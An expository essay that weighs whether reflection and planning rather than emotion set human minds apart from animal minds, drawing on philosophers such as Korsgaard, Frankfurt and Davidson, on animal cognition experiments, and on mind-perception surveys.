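# Is Rational Planning, Rather Than Emotion, What Distinguishes Human Minds from Animal Minds?

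## The claim and the terms it depends on

Philosophers have long asked what distinguishes human minds from the minds of other animals. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, ask this too. One popular answer is reason. On this view, humans differ from other animals because they plan, reflect on their own reasons and correct themselves. Emotion does not set humans apart, because other animals have emotions much as humans do. Aristotle held a version of this view, while Hume and Darwin stressed how much humans and other animals have in common.

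The answer combines two claims that need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other. The first is that other animals also have emotions, so emotion does not distinguish humans. The second is that only humans reflect, plan and correct themselves. If chimpanzees have emotions and also plan for tomorrow, the first claim is true and the second is false. If only humans plan, but emotion requires a kind of conscious experience that only human brains produce, then the first claim is false.

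Finding fear, anger and affection in other animals would not rule out emotion as a distinguishing mark, because humans could still have further emotions of their own, such as guilt over a broken promise. The claim about reason groups together abilities that an animal might have separately. A crow that planned for tomorrow would not necessarily be asking whether its beliefs were justified.

### Planning and foresight

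To plan is to choose an action now because of a future outcome one has in mind, rather than because the action or object has brought a reward before. Someone who takes an umbrella on a dry morning is planning if they take it because rain is forecast, but not if they take it out of habit. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases, which is most of the difficulty in studying planning in creatures that cannot explain themselves.

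In *Human Minds*, Papineau considers whether reasoning from means to ends distinguishes humans. He notes that nearly all animals, even sea cucumbers, have some way of fitting their behaviour to their circumstances, so the definition has to pick out a particular way of doing it. He imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples at predators when threatened. If a predator appeared when there were no apples on the ground, the primate would have to combine "shaking gives apples" with "apples drive off predators" to see that it should shake the tree, and neither habit contains that link.

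Foresight, which psychologists also call mental time travel, is imagining specific future situations, including ones never experienced. *The evolution of foresight*, by Suddendorf and Corballis, gives the example of a job candidate who imagines the questions a panel might ask and tries out replies. The paper distinguishes this from merely knowing that something will happen. A person can know that the sun will set without picturing the sunset.

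Much behaviour that serves the future involves no planning. Natural selection can explain why a hibernating animal hoards food before its first winter, even if the animal has no thought of winter. Suddendorf and Corballis sort other future-directed behaviour by how flexible it is. An animal may learn that a sound comes before food and salivate in response, but only while the signal is present. General knowledge is more flexible because one can recall it at will: a person who knows that the shops close on Sunday buys bread on Saturday. Imagining a particular occasion lets a person plan for its details, such as who will sit next to whom at a dinner party.

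"Acting for the future" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, an animal works or waits now for a reward that comes later. In the strong sense, it imagines a situation it has never experienced and acts on what it imagined. Planning falls between the two, because the animal must represent an outcome but need not imagine a new or detailed scene. Evidence that an animal acts for the future in the weak sense does not show that it does so in the strong sense.

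### Reflection and self-correction

Reflection is considering one's own beliefs or desires and asking whether they are good reasons to believe or act. A juror who dislikes the defendant is reflecting when she asks whether her dislike is any reason to think him guilty. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, describes a range of uses of the word "thought". The least demanding covers very simple mental processes. At the other end, some philosophers hold that genuine rational thinking requires a capacity to reflect on one's thoughts, evaluate them and correct them. Whether animals think depends a good deal on which use is meant.

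Self-correction is changing one's own belief, plan or impulse because one has detected a fault in it. For example, a diner adds up the bill, sees that the total is less than the price of the wine, and adds again. Sometimes the fault is in the evidence for a belief. Philosophers call information that removes the justification for a belief a defeater. Some defeaters support an alternative, while others, called undercutting defeaters, undermine the evidence for the belief without directly supporting an alternative. For example, someone who thinks a wall is pink and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it loses the reason to think it is pink, but doesn't learn what colour it is.

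Both abilities overlap with metacognition, which is monitoring one's own knowledge or confidence and using the result to guide behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on metacognition distinguishes a form based on feelings from a form based on concepts. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue feels that they know it and keeps trying to recall it. A person who thinks "I never remember names from loud parties, so I had better check the guest list" has made a judgement about their own memory and can give the grounds for it. Sensing uncertainty is metacognition in the weak sense, while judging one's reasons, as the juror must, is metacognition in the strong sense.

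Critics and defenders of the feeling-based form disagree about how weak the weak sense can be. In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described the control of behaviour as a loop that compares the present state with the goal, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats until no difference remains. Adding up a bill twice fits this description. Keeping one's balance arguably fits it too, but the critics think it absurd to call that metacognition. One of them, the philosopher Peter Carruthers, counts uncertainty as metacognitive only when there is an explicit judgement about it. Defenders reply that metacognition involves assessing the quality of information, such as whether a memory is right, and that keeping one's balance involves no such assessment.

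If some self-monitoring works through feelings of knowing, error or confusion, then some self-correction depends on states that resemble emotions. That would make it harder to treat reason and emotion as opposites.

### Emotion and feeling

An emotion is a coordinated response to something that matters to the organism, with bodily, behavioural and evaluative parts. When a car pulls out in front of a cyclist, her heart pounds, she grabs the brakes, and she sees the car as a danger. A feeling is the conscious experience that may accompany an emotion, such as the cyclist's fright. An emotion can also occur without the feeling, as when a man is curt with everyone all morning and realises he is angry only when a colleague asks at lunch.

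Kret, Massen and de Waal (2022), in *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, draw nearly the same line. They hold that emotions prepare the organism to act and that researchers can infer them from behaviour and physiology, while feelings are private and, in animals, mostly inaccessible. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on emotion, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and others would instead reserve "emotion" and words like "fear" for cases with evidence of conscious experience. They would describe a mouse that freezes at a threat as showing threat-related freezing, not fear.

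Under that usage, no animal could count as having emotions, because no animal can report its experience, and the emotion half of the claim would be false by definition. The broader definition at least makes that half testable. A racing heart and flight from danger then count as evidence of emotion, though only as indirect evidence of feeling.

### Associative learning and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

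Associative learning is the main alternative to planning as an explanation of clever animal behaviour. In this kind of learning, the value of stimuli and responses changes with the outcomes that follow them. It has two basic forms. In Pavlovian conditioning, a dog that has often heard a bell before dinner comes to respond to the bell as it responds to food. In instrumental conditioning, a dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits will sit more often.

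Conditioned reinforcement makes associative learning a serious rival to planning as an explanation of behaviour. In this process, a neutral object becomes rewarding because it has reliably preceded a reward. Papineau's example is an animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food. The animal comes to want to reach the landmark, and reaching it can then strengthen other behaviour even when no food follows, although the effect wears off if food never follows again. Whatever reliably comes before the landmark can also acquire some of its value, so an animal can build up a long chain of actions that ends in food without representing the food at the start. An ape that picks up a stick and holds on to it for an hour may have a use in mind, or it may just have come to find sticks rewarding.

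Suppose the primate with no apples to hand has learned from feeding to want apples for their own sake, and that seeing a predator also makes it want them. It will then shake the tree, and an observer would probably credit it with a plan. Papineau is willing to call this combination of habits an inference, but the animal does not need to manipulate anything like sentences to make it.

A stricter test of planning is whether an animal acts for a future need it does not feel now. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which goes back to work by Doris Bischof-Köhler and Norbert Bischof in 1985, is that only humans do this, as when they shop for dinner straight after a large lunch. Squirrels store food for the winter, but Suddendorf and Corballis answer that food-storing may be largely instinctive, and that the hypothesis can still apply to flexible behaviour outside a species' instincts. They favour a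 test in which an animal drinks until it is no longer thirsty, and then gets a chance to secure a drink for a later situation that will make it thirsty. The behaviour should not be typical of the species, and the evidence is stronger if the same animal also passes with other needs, places and intervals.

According to the commentary *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (2015), research on animal planning has often treated refuting the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis as the "gold standard". But the hypothesis is narrower than the claim that rational planning distinguishes human minds from animal minds. An ape that saves a tool to get grapes tomorrow, when it would also eat grapes now, does not refute the hypothesis. It still planned if it saved the tool because it represented tomorrow's grapes.

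### Morgan's canon

When both planning and association could explain what an animal did, many researchers apply Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under this rule, one should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's dog once lifted a gate latch with its head by accident, got out, and in time learned to open the gate that way. Association can explain this without supposing that the dog understood latches.

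Morgan's canon is usually read as a rule to prefer the simpler mental explanation, and the standard objection is that "simpler" has several conflicting meanings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on the canon, contrasts the explanation with the fewest mental processes and the explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes. Kret and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a chimpanzee that backs slowly away from a snake while giving soft alarm calls. The explanation with the fewest mental processes is that the chimpanzee feels no fear. But humans and chimpanzees are closely related, so the explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes is that it acts this way for the same reason a frightened human would. Kret and colleagues add that researchers seldom apply the canon to human behaviour. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary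 criterion of its truth".

Morgan's canon may have a better justification than simplicity. In *Lloyd Morgan's good argument for his canon* (2025), Clatterbuck and Sober trace this justification to Morgan's assumptions that an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both hold, a higher faculty would not have evolved unless it did something the lower ones could not. They present this argument without endorsing it, and both assumptions are open to challenge.

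Despite the objection, the canon still has a modest use in deciding which explanation to test first. When researchers know that a species learns by association, they should test that explanation before crediting the animal with something more. An associative explanation that nobody has ruled out remains possible, but it still needs evidence of its own.

### Differences of degree and of kind

Two individuals differ in degree when one has more of a capacity they share, and in kind when one has a capacity the other lacks. An adult runs faster than a toddler, which is a difference of degree, but only the adult can read, which is a difference of kind.

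A difference in degree can produce a difference in kind, because enough of one capacity can make another possible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on uniquely human cognition, gives the example of recognising the pattern ABAB, which requires a memory of at least four items. An animal that can hold only three cannot recognise the pattern at all, even though its memory is only slightly smaller than that of an animal that can hold four. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, add that human minds may be distinctive because of a combination of capacities. For example, several species might have foresight, but it might be far more useful to a species whose members can also discuss their plans.

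The word "only" makes the part about reason a claim about a difference in kind. The claim that humans plan further ahead than other animals is much safer, but it is about a difference in degree. "Only humans" also doesn't mean "all humans", since a capacity found in some people and in no other species would still be unique to humans.

### What would count against the claim

Evidence from a single species would be enough to refute the claim that human minds differ in kind from animal minds. The part of the claim about reason would be seriously challenged if some animal chose an action for the sake of a future outcome in a setup that excluded instinct, past reward and conditioned reinforcement. For self-correction, the strongest counterevidence would be an animal that gave up a belief because it had learned that its evidence was bad. Since this part of the claim covers several abilities, such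 results could refute it for planning without refuting it for reflection.

To challenge the emotion half, one would need to show either that animals' apparent emotions are isolated reflexes with no coordinated evaluation behind them, or that humans have emotions that animals lack and that help explain what is distinctive about human minds. The contrast between the halves would also be weaker if people reasoned badly once their emotions were impaired, because "reason rather than emotion" would then be a poor description of human minds.

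Philosophical argument can clarify what an ability involves and whether it requires another, but cannot settle which animals have that ability. Surveys of what people or researchers believe can show where they disagree, but are weak evidence about animals. Experiments have the great advantage of letting researchers control what an animal has previously found rewarding. But as Laland and Seed point out, every test draws on many abilities, so a difference in performance does not identify the mechanism behind it. An ape may fail a planning task because it lost track of the objects, so its failure does not show that it cannot plan.

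Field observation shows how animals handle problems that matter to them, but there is usually no record of what they learned before. Brain recordings can show activity, just before an animal chooses, that corresponds to a place or option not in front of it. It takes further work to find out whether the animal uses that activity to choose, and it is harder still to find out whether it experiences anything. Studies of patients can test whether one human ability depends on another by checking what remains after illness or injury damages one of them. But brain damage rarely affects only one ability, and results from people don't automatically apply to other species.

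## Philosophical arguments that reflection sets humans apart

Aristotle held that living things differ in the kind of soul they have, where "soul" means roughly whatever a living thing loses when it dies. *On the Unsuitability of Human Dogs*, an essay on medieval ideas of reason, lists his three kinds. All living things have a vegetative soul, which lets them grow, feed and reproduce. Animals also have a sensitive soul, which lets them perceive. Only humans have a rational soul too. Appetite and fear belong to the sensitive soul, so in this scheme humans share them with dogs.

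In the seventeenth century, Descartes denied that animals reason and attributed even their cleverest behaviour to their passions. Rowlands, in *Animals Are More Rational Than You Think*, quotes his example of a magpie that has learned to say good day to its mistress. Descartes thought that if the bird has always been given a titbit for saying it, the words express its hope of eating and require no thought. This is close to the modern contrast, since it grants emotion to both humans and animals but thought only to humans. But it is unclear how much emotion Descartes granted animals. Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, describes the Cartesian view as holding that animals have no conscious experiences. On that reading, the magpie's hope would be a bodily process that it does not feel.

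Rowlands thinks the magpie example is self-defeating. The bird hopes for food because food has always followed, so it has generalised from past cases, which is a kind of reasoning. This objection works only if learning from repeated rewards counts as reasoning. Instrumental conditioning would also explain the magpie's behaviour, and Descartes could have accepted that explanation.

Hume called such learning reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he wrote that animals are plainly "endowed with thought and reason as well as men". He argued that animals fit means to ends much as people do, and that similar behaviour probably has similar causes. A dog that has burned itself avoids the fire, though it has no proof that fire will go on being hot. Hume thought that people have no such proof either and also rely on habit. He made animals and people seem more alike partly by taking a lower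 view of human reasoning. He also made reason the servant of the passions, but that is a separate claim.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". In the same book, he defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them, and he saw no reason to think any of the lower animals could do this. He expected the ability to arise in any social animal whose intellect developed far enough, so it could have evolved gradually and still belong to only one living species.

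### Korsgaard on stepping back from an impulse

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who builds on Kant, has given probably the best-known modern argument that human and animal minds differ in kind. *Interacting with Animals* presents it roughly as follows.

1. An animal sees the world through its desires and fears. A hungry dog sees meat as appetising, and need not know that it is hungry.
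2. Humans know that they have these desires and fears, and also know that they are being moved by them.
3. Someone who notices that fear is pushing her to run can ask whether she should let it.
4. Someone who can ask this can also act on the answer. Korsgaard calls this normative self-government.
5. As far as anyone knows, no other animal does this.

Korsgaard allows that animals may have some self-consciousness. A tiger that stays downwind of her prey is keeping track of where she is, and an animal that makes a gesture of submission is keeping track of its rank. Koko the gorilla and Alex the grey parrot, who both had some language training, could express something like "I want". But Korsgaard thinks only humans are aware of the grounds of their beliefs and actions. Koko might have known that she wanted a banana without asking whether wanting it was a good reason to take it.

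She also separates reason from intelligence, which is learning how the world works and using that knowledge to get what one wants. Reason is asking whether one's motives justify one's actions and one's evidence justifies one's beliefs. As Kohler (2021) summarises the result, an animal can choose between hiding places but has no control over what makes hiding worthwhile, so it chooses means and not ends.

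An ape that kept a tool to use the next day would be showing intelligence in Korsgaard's sense, so her argument could still hold even if many apes did this. For the same reason, her argument does not support the idea that only humans plan.

The argument also applies to kindness. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) argues that morality depends on the form of the motive and not just on what it leads one to do. A chimpanzee may share food out of affection, but a moral agent can share it because she thinks she ought to. Korsgaard is responding to biologists who find the beginnings of morality in the altruism of our nearest relatives.

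Premise 5 is the most open to challenge, and Korsgaard herself calls it an empirical question. It is also hard to test. People often act without asking whether they should, so the argument can only require that they are able to ask, and researchers could easily miss that ability in an animal that seldom used it. Behaviour that looks like a change of mind might also be one impulse giving way to a stronger one.

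### Frankfurt on wanting to have a desire

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, argued that the difference lies in the will. His "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette (a first-order desire) and also want not to want it (a second-order desire).

Frankfurt's argument requires a particular kind of second-order desire, which he calls a second-order volition. Someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A therapist might want to feel a craving for heroin so that she can understand her patients, but not want to take any. She has a second-order desire, but it isn't a volition because she doesn't want that craving to move her to act. Frankfurt calls creatures with no second-order volitions "wantons", and he includes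 animals and small children among them.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two addicts who have the same craving and take the same drug. One hates the craving and feels defeated by it. The other, the wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that only the first could find his lack of freedom a problem, because only he has a view about what his will should be. One objection, in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the paper, is that the definition of a person looks "a bit stipulative", since most of us would still call an adult with no such volitions a person.

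A bigger worry for the comparison with animals is that Frankfurt assumed, without arguing for it, that animals have no second-order volitions. We can learn from his argument what to look for, but not whether any animal has it. A monkey that turned its back on a tempting sweet, for example, might be trying to weaken its own desire, or it might just have learned that turning away brings a bigger sweet later.

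Frankfurt's view also fits badly with the idea that planning is what distinguishes humans from animals. He allowed that a wanton could deliberate very well about how to get what it wanted, but it has no preference about which of its wants should prevail. If he is right, having such a preference, rather than planning well, makes someone a person.

### Davidson on belief and surprise

Donald Davidson's argument in "Rational Animals" (1982) goes further than either of these, because if it is sound, animals have no beliefs to reflect on. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find nothing. According to Davidson, surprise is more than being startled, because it involves noticing that what one believed was false. To notice that, one needs the concept of a belief, meaning something that can be true or false. Davidson thought that any creature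 with beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise, and so must have the concept of a belief.

Davidson then linked the concept of belief to language. To understand that a belief could be false, you have to grasp the difference between how things seem and how they are. Davidson could see only one way to learn this difference, which is to talk with someone about the same objects and find that the two of you can disagree. A creature without language would then have no concept of belief, and therefore no beliefs.

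The hardest step to accept in Davidson's argument is that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, imagine a thirsty gazelle that scans a waterhole, sees no predators and believes it is safe. When a bush rustles, the gazelle comes to believe the waterhole is unsafe and runs. It can change its belief just by being sensitive to evidence about predators, without thinking about the belief it held before. Davidson could deny that these states are beliefs, but he would need a reason that didn't assume his conclusion.

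Some philosophers take intermediate positions. Danón describes Michael Dummett's view that animals have "proto-thoughts", which occur only in connection with what they are perceiving and doing at the time. Ruth Millikan holds that many animals have representations that both describe a situation and direct a response to it, so the animal needs no inference to get from one to the other. On her account, the representation can concern something distant, but the animal has it only in response to a present sign. An advantage of these views is that they can be tested, since an animal that used information about tomorrow without any present sign of it would be a problem for them.

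### Boyle on whether reason changes the whole mind

Even if only humans reflect, they might have either an ordinary animal mind with reflection added or a different sort of mind altogether. Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, calls the first view additive. An additive theory explains perception and desire without mentioning reasons, then adds a separate capacity that monitors and regulates them. Boyle prefers what he calls a transformative view. He writes in *Essentially Rational Animals* that rationality transforms all our principal mental powers.

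He raises two difficulties for the additive view and compares both with classic problems for Descartes' separation of mind from body. The Interaction Problem is how reason could affect perception and desire in the right way if they are independent of it. When a walker sees that the growling dog is on a chain, her fear usually fades because of what she has understood, and she doesn't normally have to calm it from outside, as a rider calms a horse. The Unity Problem is why she should say "I am afraid" rather than "it is afraid", which would seem more accurate if reason merely oversaw an animal that perceives and desires.

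Boyle associates the additive view with Descartes and the transformative view with Aristotle. *Human Rationality* (2021) questions both pairings. Aristotle's three souls can sound like three layers, although a defender of Boyle would say that the rational soul changes how a human perceives and wants.

These views differ on whether emotion helps distinguish human minds from animal minds. On the additive view, a woman's fear of a snake could be the same state as a monkey's, and she would differ from the monkey in being able to think about it. Humans and animals would then share emotion in a straightforward sense. On the transformative view, her fear is already the fear of someone who can ask whether the snake is dangerous. If the snake turns out to be a rope, her fear was mistaken, and if she keeps fearing the rope, she is being unreasonable. Nobody would criticise a monkey in quite that way.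 Human emotion would then be part of what distinguishes human minds, so "reason rather than emotion" would be a false choice.

The transformative view risks making animals' minds too unlike ours. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk abstract from Washington University in St. Louis, argues that if animals don't perceive in precisely the sense we do, then they don't perceive at all. The same argument would apply to fear, and it is very hard to believe that monkeys are never afraid. A transformative theorist can answer that human fear and monkey fear are two forms of one thing, as a square and a triangle are both shapes. That seems a fair answer, but it concedes that humans and animals share emotion at that more general level.

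Phobias pose a problem for both sides. A man who knows that house spiders are harmless may still be terrified of one, which suggests that some fear does not respond to reason. But unlike a frightened bird, he will probably also be embarrassed by his fear. Finding the same brain regions or hormones active in the man and the bird wouldn't settle the dispute, because both views allow for shared biological mechanisms.

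### Kornblith on the value of reflection

The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection is as great an achievement as all these arguments imply. In *On Reflection* (2012), he accepts that people reflect but argues that philosophers have expected too much of it.

Kornblith first questions whether reflection is reliable. Reflection is supposed to catch mistakes in our ordinary beliefs, but it is also a way of forming beliefs and can go wrong in the same ways. He draws on psychological research into how badly people explain their own judgements. In a well-known 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about quality and almost never mentioned position. Examining her reasons might have made a shopper more confident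 in her choice without making her judgement more accurate.

He also argues that requiring reflection leads to a regress. If a belief is unjustified until one has checked it, then the belief that the check went well needs checking too, and so on. The regress stops only if some belief can be justified without anyone reflecting on it. In that case, the gazelle's belief about the waterhole might be justified too.

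Both objections have replies. A check can be useful without being perfect. Publishers employ proofreaders, even though they miss errors, because a second reading catches some of what the first one missed. But reflection helps in this way only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the judgment it checks, and the stockings study gives us reason to doubt that they do. Korsgaard can reply to the regress objection that her argument requires only that we can question any given impulse, not that we question all of them.

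Kornblith's arguments do not show that animals reflect, and reflection could be unreliable and still be found only in humans. His arguments are a stronger objection to the idea that a creature has to reflect to be rational. Philosophers rely on that idea to move from "animals don't reflect" to "animals aren't rational".

### Rational choice without language

Rowlands challenges the same idea with apparent examples of logical reasoning in animals. He retells the ancient story of Chrysippus' dog, which follows a rabbit to where the path splits into three. The dog sniffs the first path, then the second, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the rabbit took one of the three paths but not the first or second, so it must have taken the third. In the laboratory version, an animal learns that food is in one of two cups, sees that one is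 empty, and has to choose. Rowlands reports that great apes, monkeys, ravens and dogs have chosen the other cup.

José Luis Bermúdez has argued that animals can't reason logically, because logic involves understanding how one thought bears on the truth of another, and animals cannot think about thoughts. Rowlands replies that a dog reasoning about a rabbit only has to think about the rabbit. Children reason this way long before anyone teaches them what a proposition is. Rowlands seems right about what the inference requires, but it is less certain that animals make it, since an animal that simply avoided empty cups would also pass the two-cup test.

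In "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds" (2017), Cameron Buckner argues more broadly that many species consider their goals and how to meet them before they act, according to *Do animals think rationally?* (Kever, 2017), a summary from his university. One of his examples is the elephants of Amboseli in Kenya, which treat adult Maasai men as a threat because these men sometimes kill elephants, but distinguish them from Kamba men and from women and children. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a skull, but Buckner also cites a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve that have reportedly learned that giraffes get stuck in a sandy river bed. He also thinks that some animals have an internal signal of how confident they are in an option and use it to choose, though he accepts that the more sophisticated kinds of thinking about thinking need language.

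How much this proves depends on what "rational" means. Melis and Monsó point out that some definitions are too easy to satisfy. If being rational means serving a goal efficiently, starlings are rational when they walk to nearby food and fly to food further off, but a digestive system might be rational too. If it means doing whatever helps one survive, plants are rational. The elephants and lions meet a higher standard, assuming that their beliefs about people and giraffes explain their behaviour. These cases would refute Descartes but not Korsgaard, who already accepts that animals are intelligent.

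Melis and Monsó therefore try to answer her on her own terms. They take reflection on evidence to involve recognising something as evidence and assessing it. This need not take language, though it can seem to because people usually show it by answering the question "Why do you believe that?" For example, someone who learns that a source is unreliable has an undercutting defeater for whatever the source indicates next. To respond properly, she has to treat the next message as evidence and discount it. That requires a thought about the message, but not a thought about her own thoughts or the ability to put any of it into words.

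If that is correct, an animal without language could reflect in at least a basic way. Melis and Monsó cite suggestive results, including experiments on belief revision in chimpanzees. They also warn that an animal may ignore a bad informant just because it is tired of finding nothing. Their argument is strongest as a reply to those who tie reflection to language by definition. It is less clear whether it shows that animals have all that Korsgaard means by reflection, because doubting a source differs from doubting one's own motives.

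### Papineau's search for a human kind of planning

None of the arguments for reflection supports the claim that only humans can plan, so that claim needs its own defence. Papineau tried to provide one by finding a form of means-end reasoning that only humans have. He set language aside because we would still need to know what it enables people to do. He then made his definition stricter each time an animal turned out to meet it.

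He began with the idea that only humans can do something new, that is, use an action in circumstances where it has never worked for them or their ancestors. Pavlov's dogs refute this, because they approach when they hear the bell even though doing so has never fed them before.

Experiments by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson count against the suggestion that only humans can use an action to get a result that it has never brought them or their ancestors. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for dry food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. When the rats were later thirsty, they did not immediately favour the chain. But after drinking the solution elsewhere while thirsty, they returned to the apparatus and pulled the chain, though doing so had never quenched their thirst before. Dickinson concluded that the rats had combined two pieces of information in something like sentences.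 Papineau thinks conditioned reinforcement is enough to explain the behaviour, as with the primate that came to want apples for their own sake.

His last proposal was that only humans can learn how to get something by watching another individual get it. He tells a story, at third hand, about monkeys in Puerto Rico whose keepers sometimes burst coconuts open in a camp fire. The monkeys enjoyed the coconuts but didn't put any in the fire themselves, and when one monkey did learn the trick, the others didn't copy it. Japanese quail did better in an experiment where they watched another quail either peck at a treadle or step on it. They copied the action only if they had seen it bring food. A follow-up found that they also had to be hungry while watching.

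Papineau calls the paper "the story of a failure" and has no further definition to offer. He still sees something special in human planning. He thinks language lets people manipulate what they know about causes logically, without limit, and people can also make complex plans and commit themselves to them in advance. The quail may be relying on something shallow, such as having come to find it rewarding to see another bird eat. But the fairly demanding kinds of means-end reasoning that Papineau tried all turned up in rats or birds. The rats he discusses were already thirsty when they pulled the chain, so their behavior doesn't show whether an animal can act for a need it will have only later.

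### Infants

Human infants cannot ask whether their desires are good reasons. On Frankfurt's account they have no second-order volitions, and on Davidson's they have no beliefs. So even if only humans reflect, reflection is not common to all human minds.

Babies are an especially difficult case for Davidson. They look longer at events that seem impossible, such as one solid object passing through another, so it is natural to say that they expected something else. Davidson could reply that they are startled rather than surprised. He also admitted that we lack good words for the stages between having no thoughts and having thoughts. It is reasonable to say that babies are in those stages, but then it is hard to see why we shouldn't say the same of apes.

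In *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022), Korsgaard considers the argument from marginal cases, which holds that moral standing can't depend on being rational because we grant standing to infants and to people with severe dementia. She agrees that animals have moral standing but rejects this argument for it. An infant, she says, is a being at a certain stage of life, not a separate kind of being. A person with dementia should function rationally and cannot, whereas a dog is not failing to function as it should.

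Critics of such replies find the appeal to kinds arbitrary, because it isn't obvious why an individual should get credit for what others of its kind can do. The replies are more convincing as descriptions of minds. An infant, unlike a puppy, is developing the ability to reflect. But the infant already feels fear and comfort, and it is unclear whether reason has transformed those feelings before the infant can reason. Boyle seems to need some account of this, while defenders of the additive view can simply say that reflection comes later.

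### What follows for moral standing

Kant drew a moral conclusion from this difference. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he divided beings into persons, who are rational and must never be treated merely as means, and things, including animals, which have only relative worth. *Rationality, Animality, and Human Nature* quotes his remark that being able to think "I" raises a human "infinitely above all the other beings on earth". He still objected to painful experiments done for mere speculation, and thought that an old horse or dog had earned its owner's gratitude. But he held that our duty to treat animals well is a duty to ourselves, because cruelty to animals weakens the sympathy we need in dealing with people.

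Jeremy Bentham, writing a few years later, thought that the capacity to suffer, rather than reason, gives a creature a moral claim. He observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. If he was right, animals share with us the capacity that matters morally, and the philosophers' arguments about reflection are irrelevant to whether animals have a moral claim.

Korsgaard discusses Peter Singer's view that people have "more to lose" by death than other animals because they anticipate and plan for the future. Singer suggests that if his dog Max died, another dog could have good experiences in Max's place. Korsgaard replies that this treats Max as a location where good experiences happen. If a person were only such a location, another person with equally satisfying plans could replace her too. But if death is bad for the one who dies, then Max's death is bad for Max.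 She calls goodness "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good for someone.

Korsgaard accepts Kant's account of how humans differ from other animals but rejects the conclusion he drew from it. If only humans can govern themselves by moral laws, the most obvious consequence is that animals have no duties to us. To show that we have duties to them, she considers what people value when they value themselves. Someone who objects to being hurt is not only defending her power to reason. She objects because pain is bad for her, as it is for any creature that can feel it. Korsgaard argues that a person who treats her own good as worth protecting is committed to treating the good of other animals the same way.

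She also does not think that reflection makes humans superior. Animals do not fall short of moral standards, because those standards do not apply to them, and a life without music is no worse for a creature that could not have enjoyed it. *Animal Selves and the Good* suggests, however, that some things may be both better and worse for animals with more unified selves, which might explain why many of us would save a person before another animal.

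Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, sees a gap in the argument for duties to animals. Even if everyone agrees that escape is good for a trapped fox, in the sense that it would be good for anyone in the fox's position, it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to help the fox escape. Korsgaard answers that a person who makes a choice does more than notice what is good for herself. She also makes it a law that everyone should count her good as a reason, and that law covers any creature that has a good. A critic can accept the rest of Korsgaard's account of reflection and still doubt that an ordinary choice, such as picking up a sandwich, makes a law for everyone.

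## Surveys of what people and researchers think is distinctively human

Surveys suggest that many people think animals feel but are much less able than humans to plan or control themselves. These opinions aren't evidence of whether animals plan, but they help explain why the claim that planning, rather than emotion, sets humans apart seems so natural. However, people also name some emotions as distinctively human, and their answers depend on what they compare humans with.

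### Experience and agency

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had visitors to a website compare 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a man, a woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents answered one question about all 78 pairs, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. A total of 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

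The researchers then looked for capacities that ranked the characters in a similar order, and found two groups, or dimensions. The first, which they called experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. The second, agency, included self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought, and accounted for 8%. Since so much of the variation was on one dimension, respondents seem mostly to have seen the characters as having more or less mind overall. The second dimension matters for characters who scored very differently on the two, such as God, who scored high on agency and low on experience.

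According to a later paper by Wegner's group, quoted in MindBlog's *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology* (2011), people typically see adult humans as capable of both experience and agency, children and animals mainly of experience, and robots mainly of agency. On this view, a baby's mind is more like a dog's than like its mother's, and the ability to plan is part of the difference.

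Respondents also connected the two dimensions with different moral judgements. The more agency they saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), and the more experience they saw in it, the more it would pain them to harm it (0.85). Kant and Bentham disagreed about whether reason or suffering gives a creature moral standing, but the respondents seem to have considered reason when judging blame and suffering when judging harm.

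These results may partly reflect how the survey presented the chimpanzee and who answered it. Respondents knew the chimpanzee only from a photo and a line describing him as Toby, a two-year-old living at an outdoor laboratory in Uganda. They compared him with, among others, a 38-year-old who worked in advertising, and an adult chimpanzee might have scored higher for agency. Seventy per cent of the respondents were Christian, and Gray and colleagues found that the more strongly religious respondents saw less agency in the chimpanzee and the dog, and more in God.

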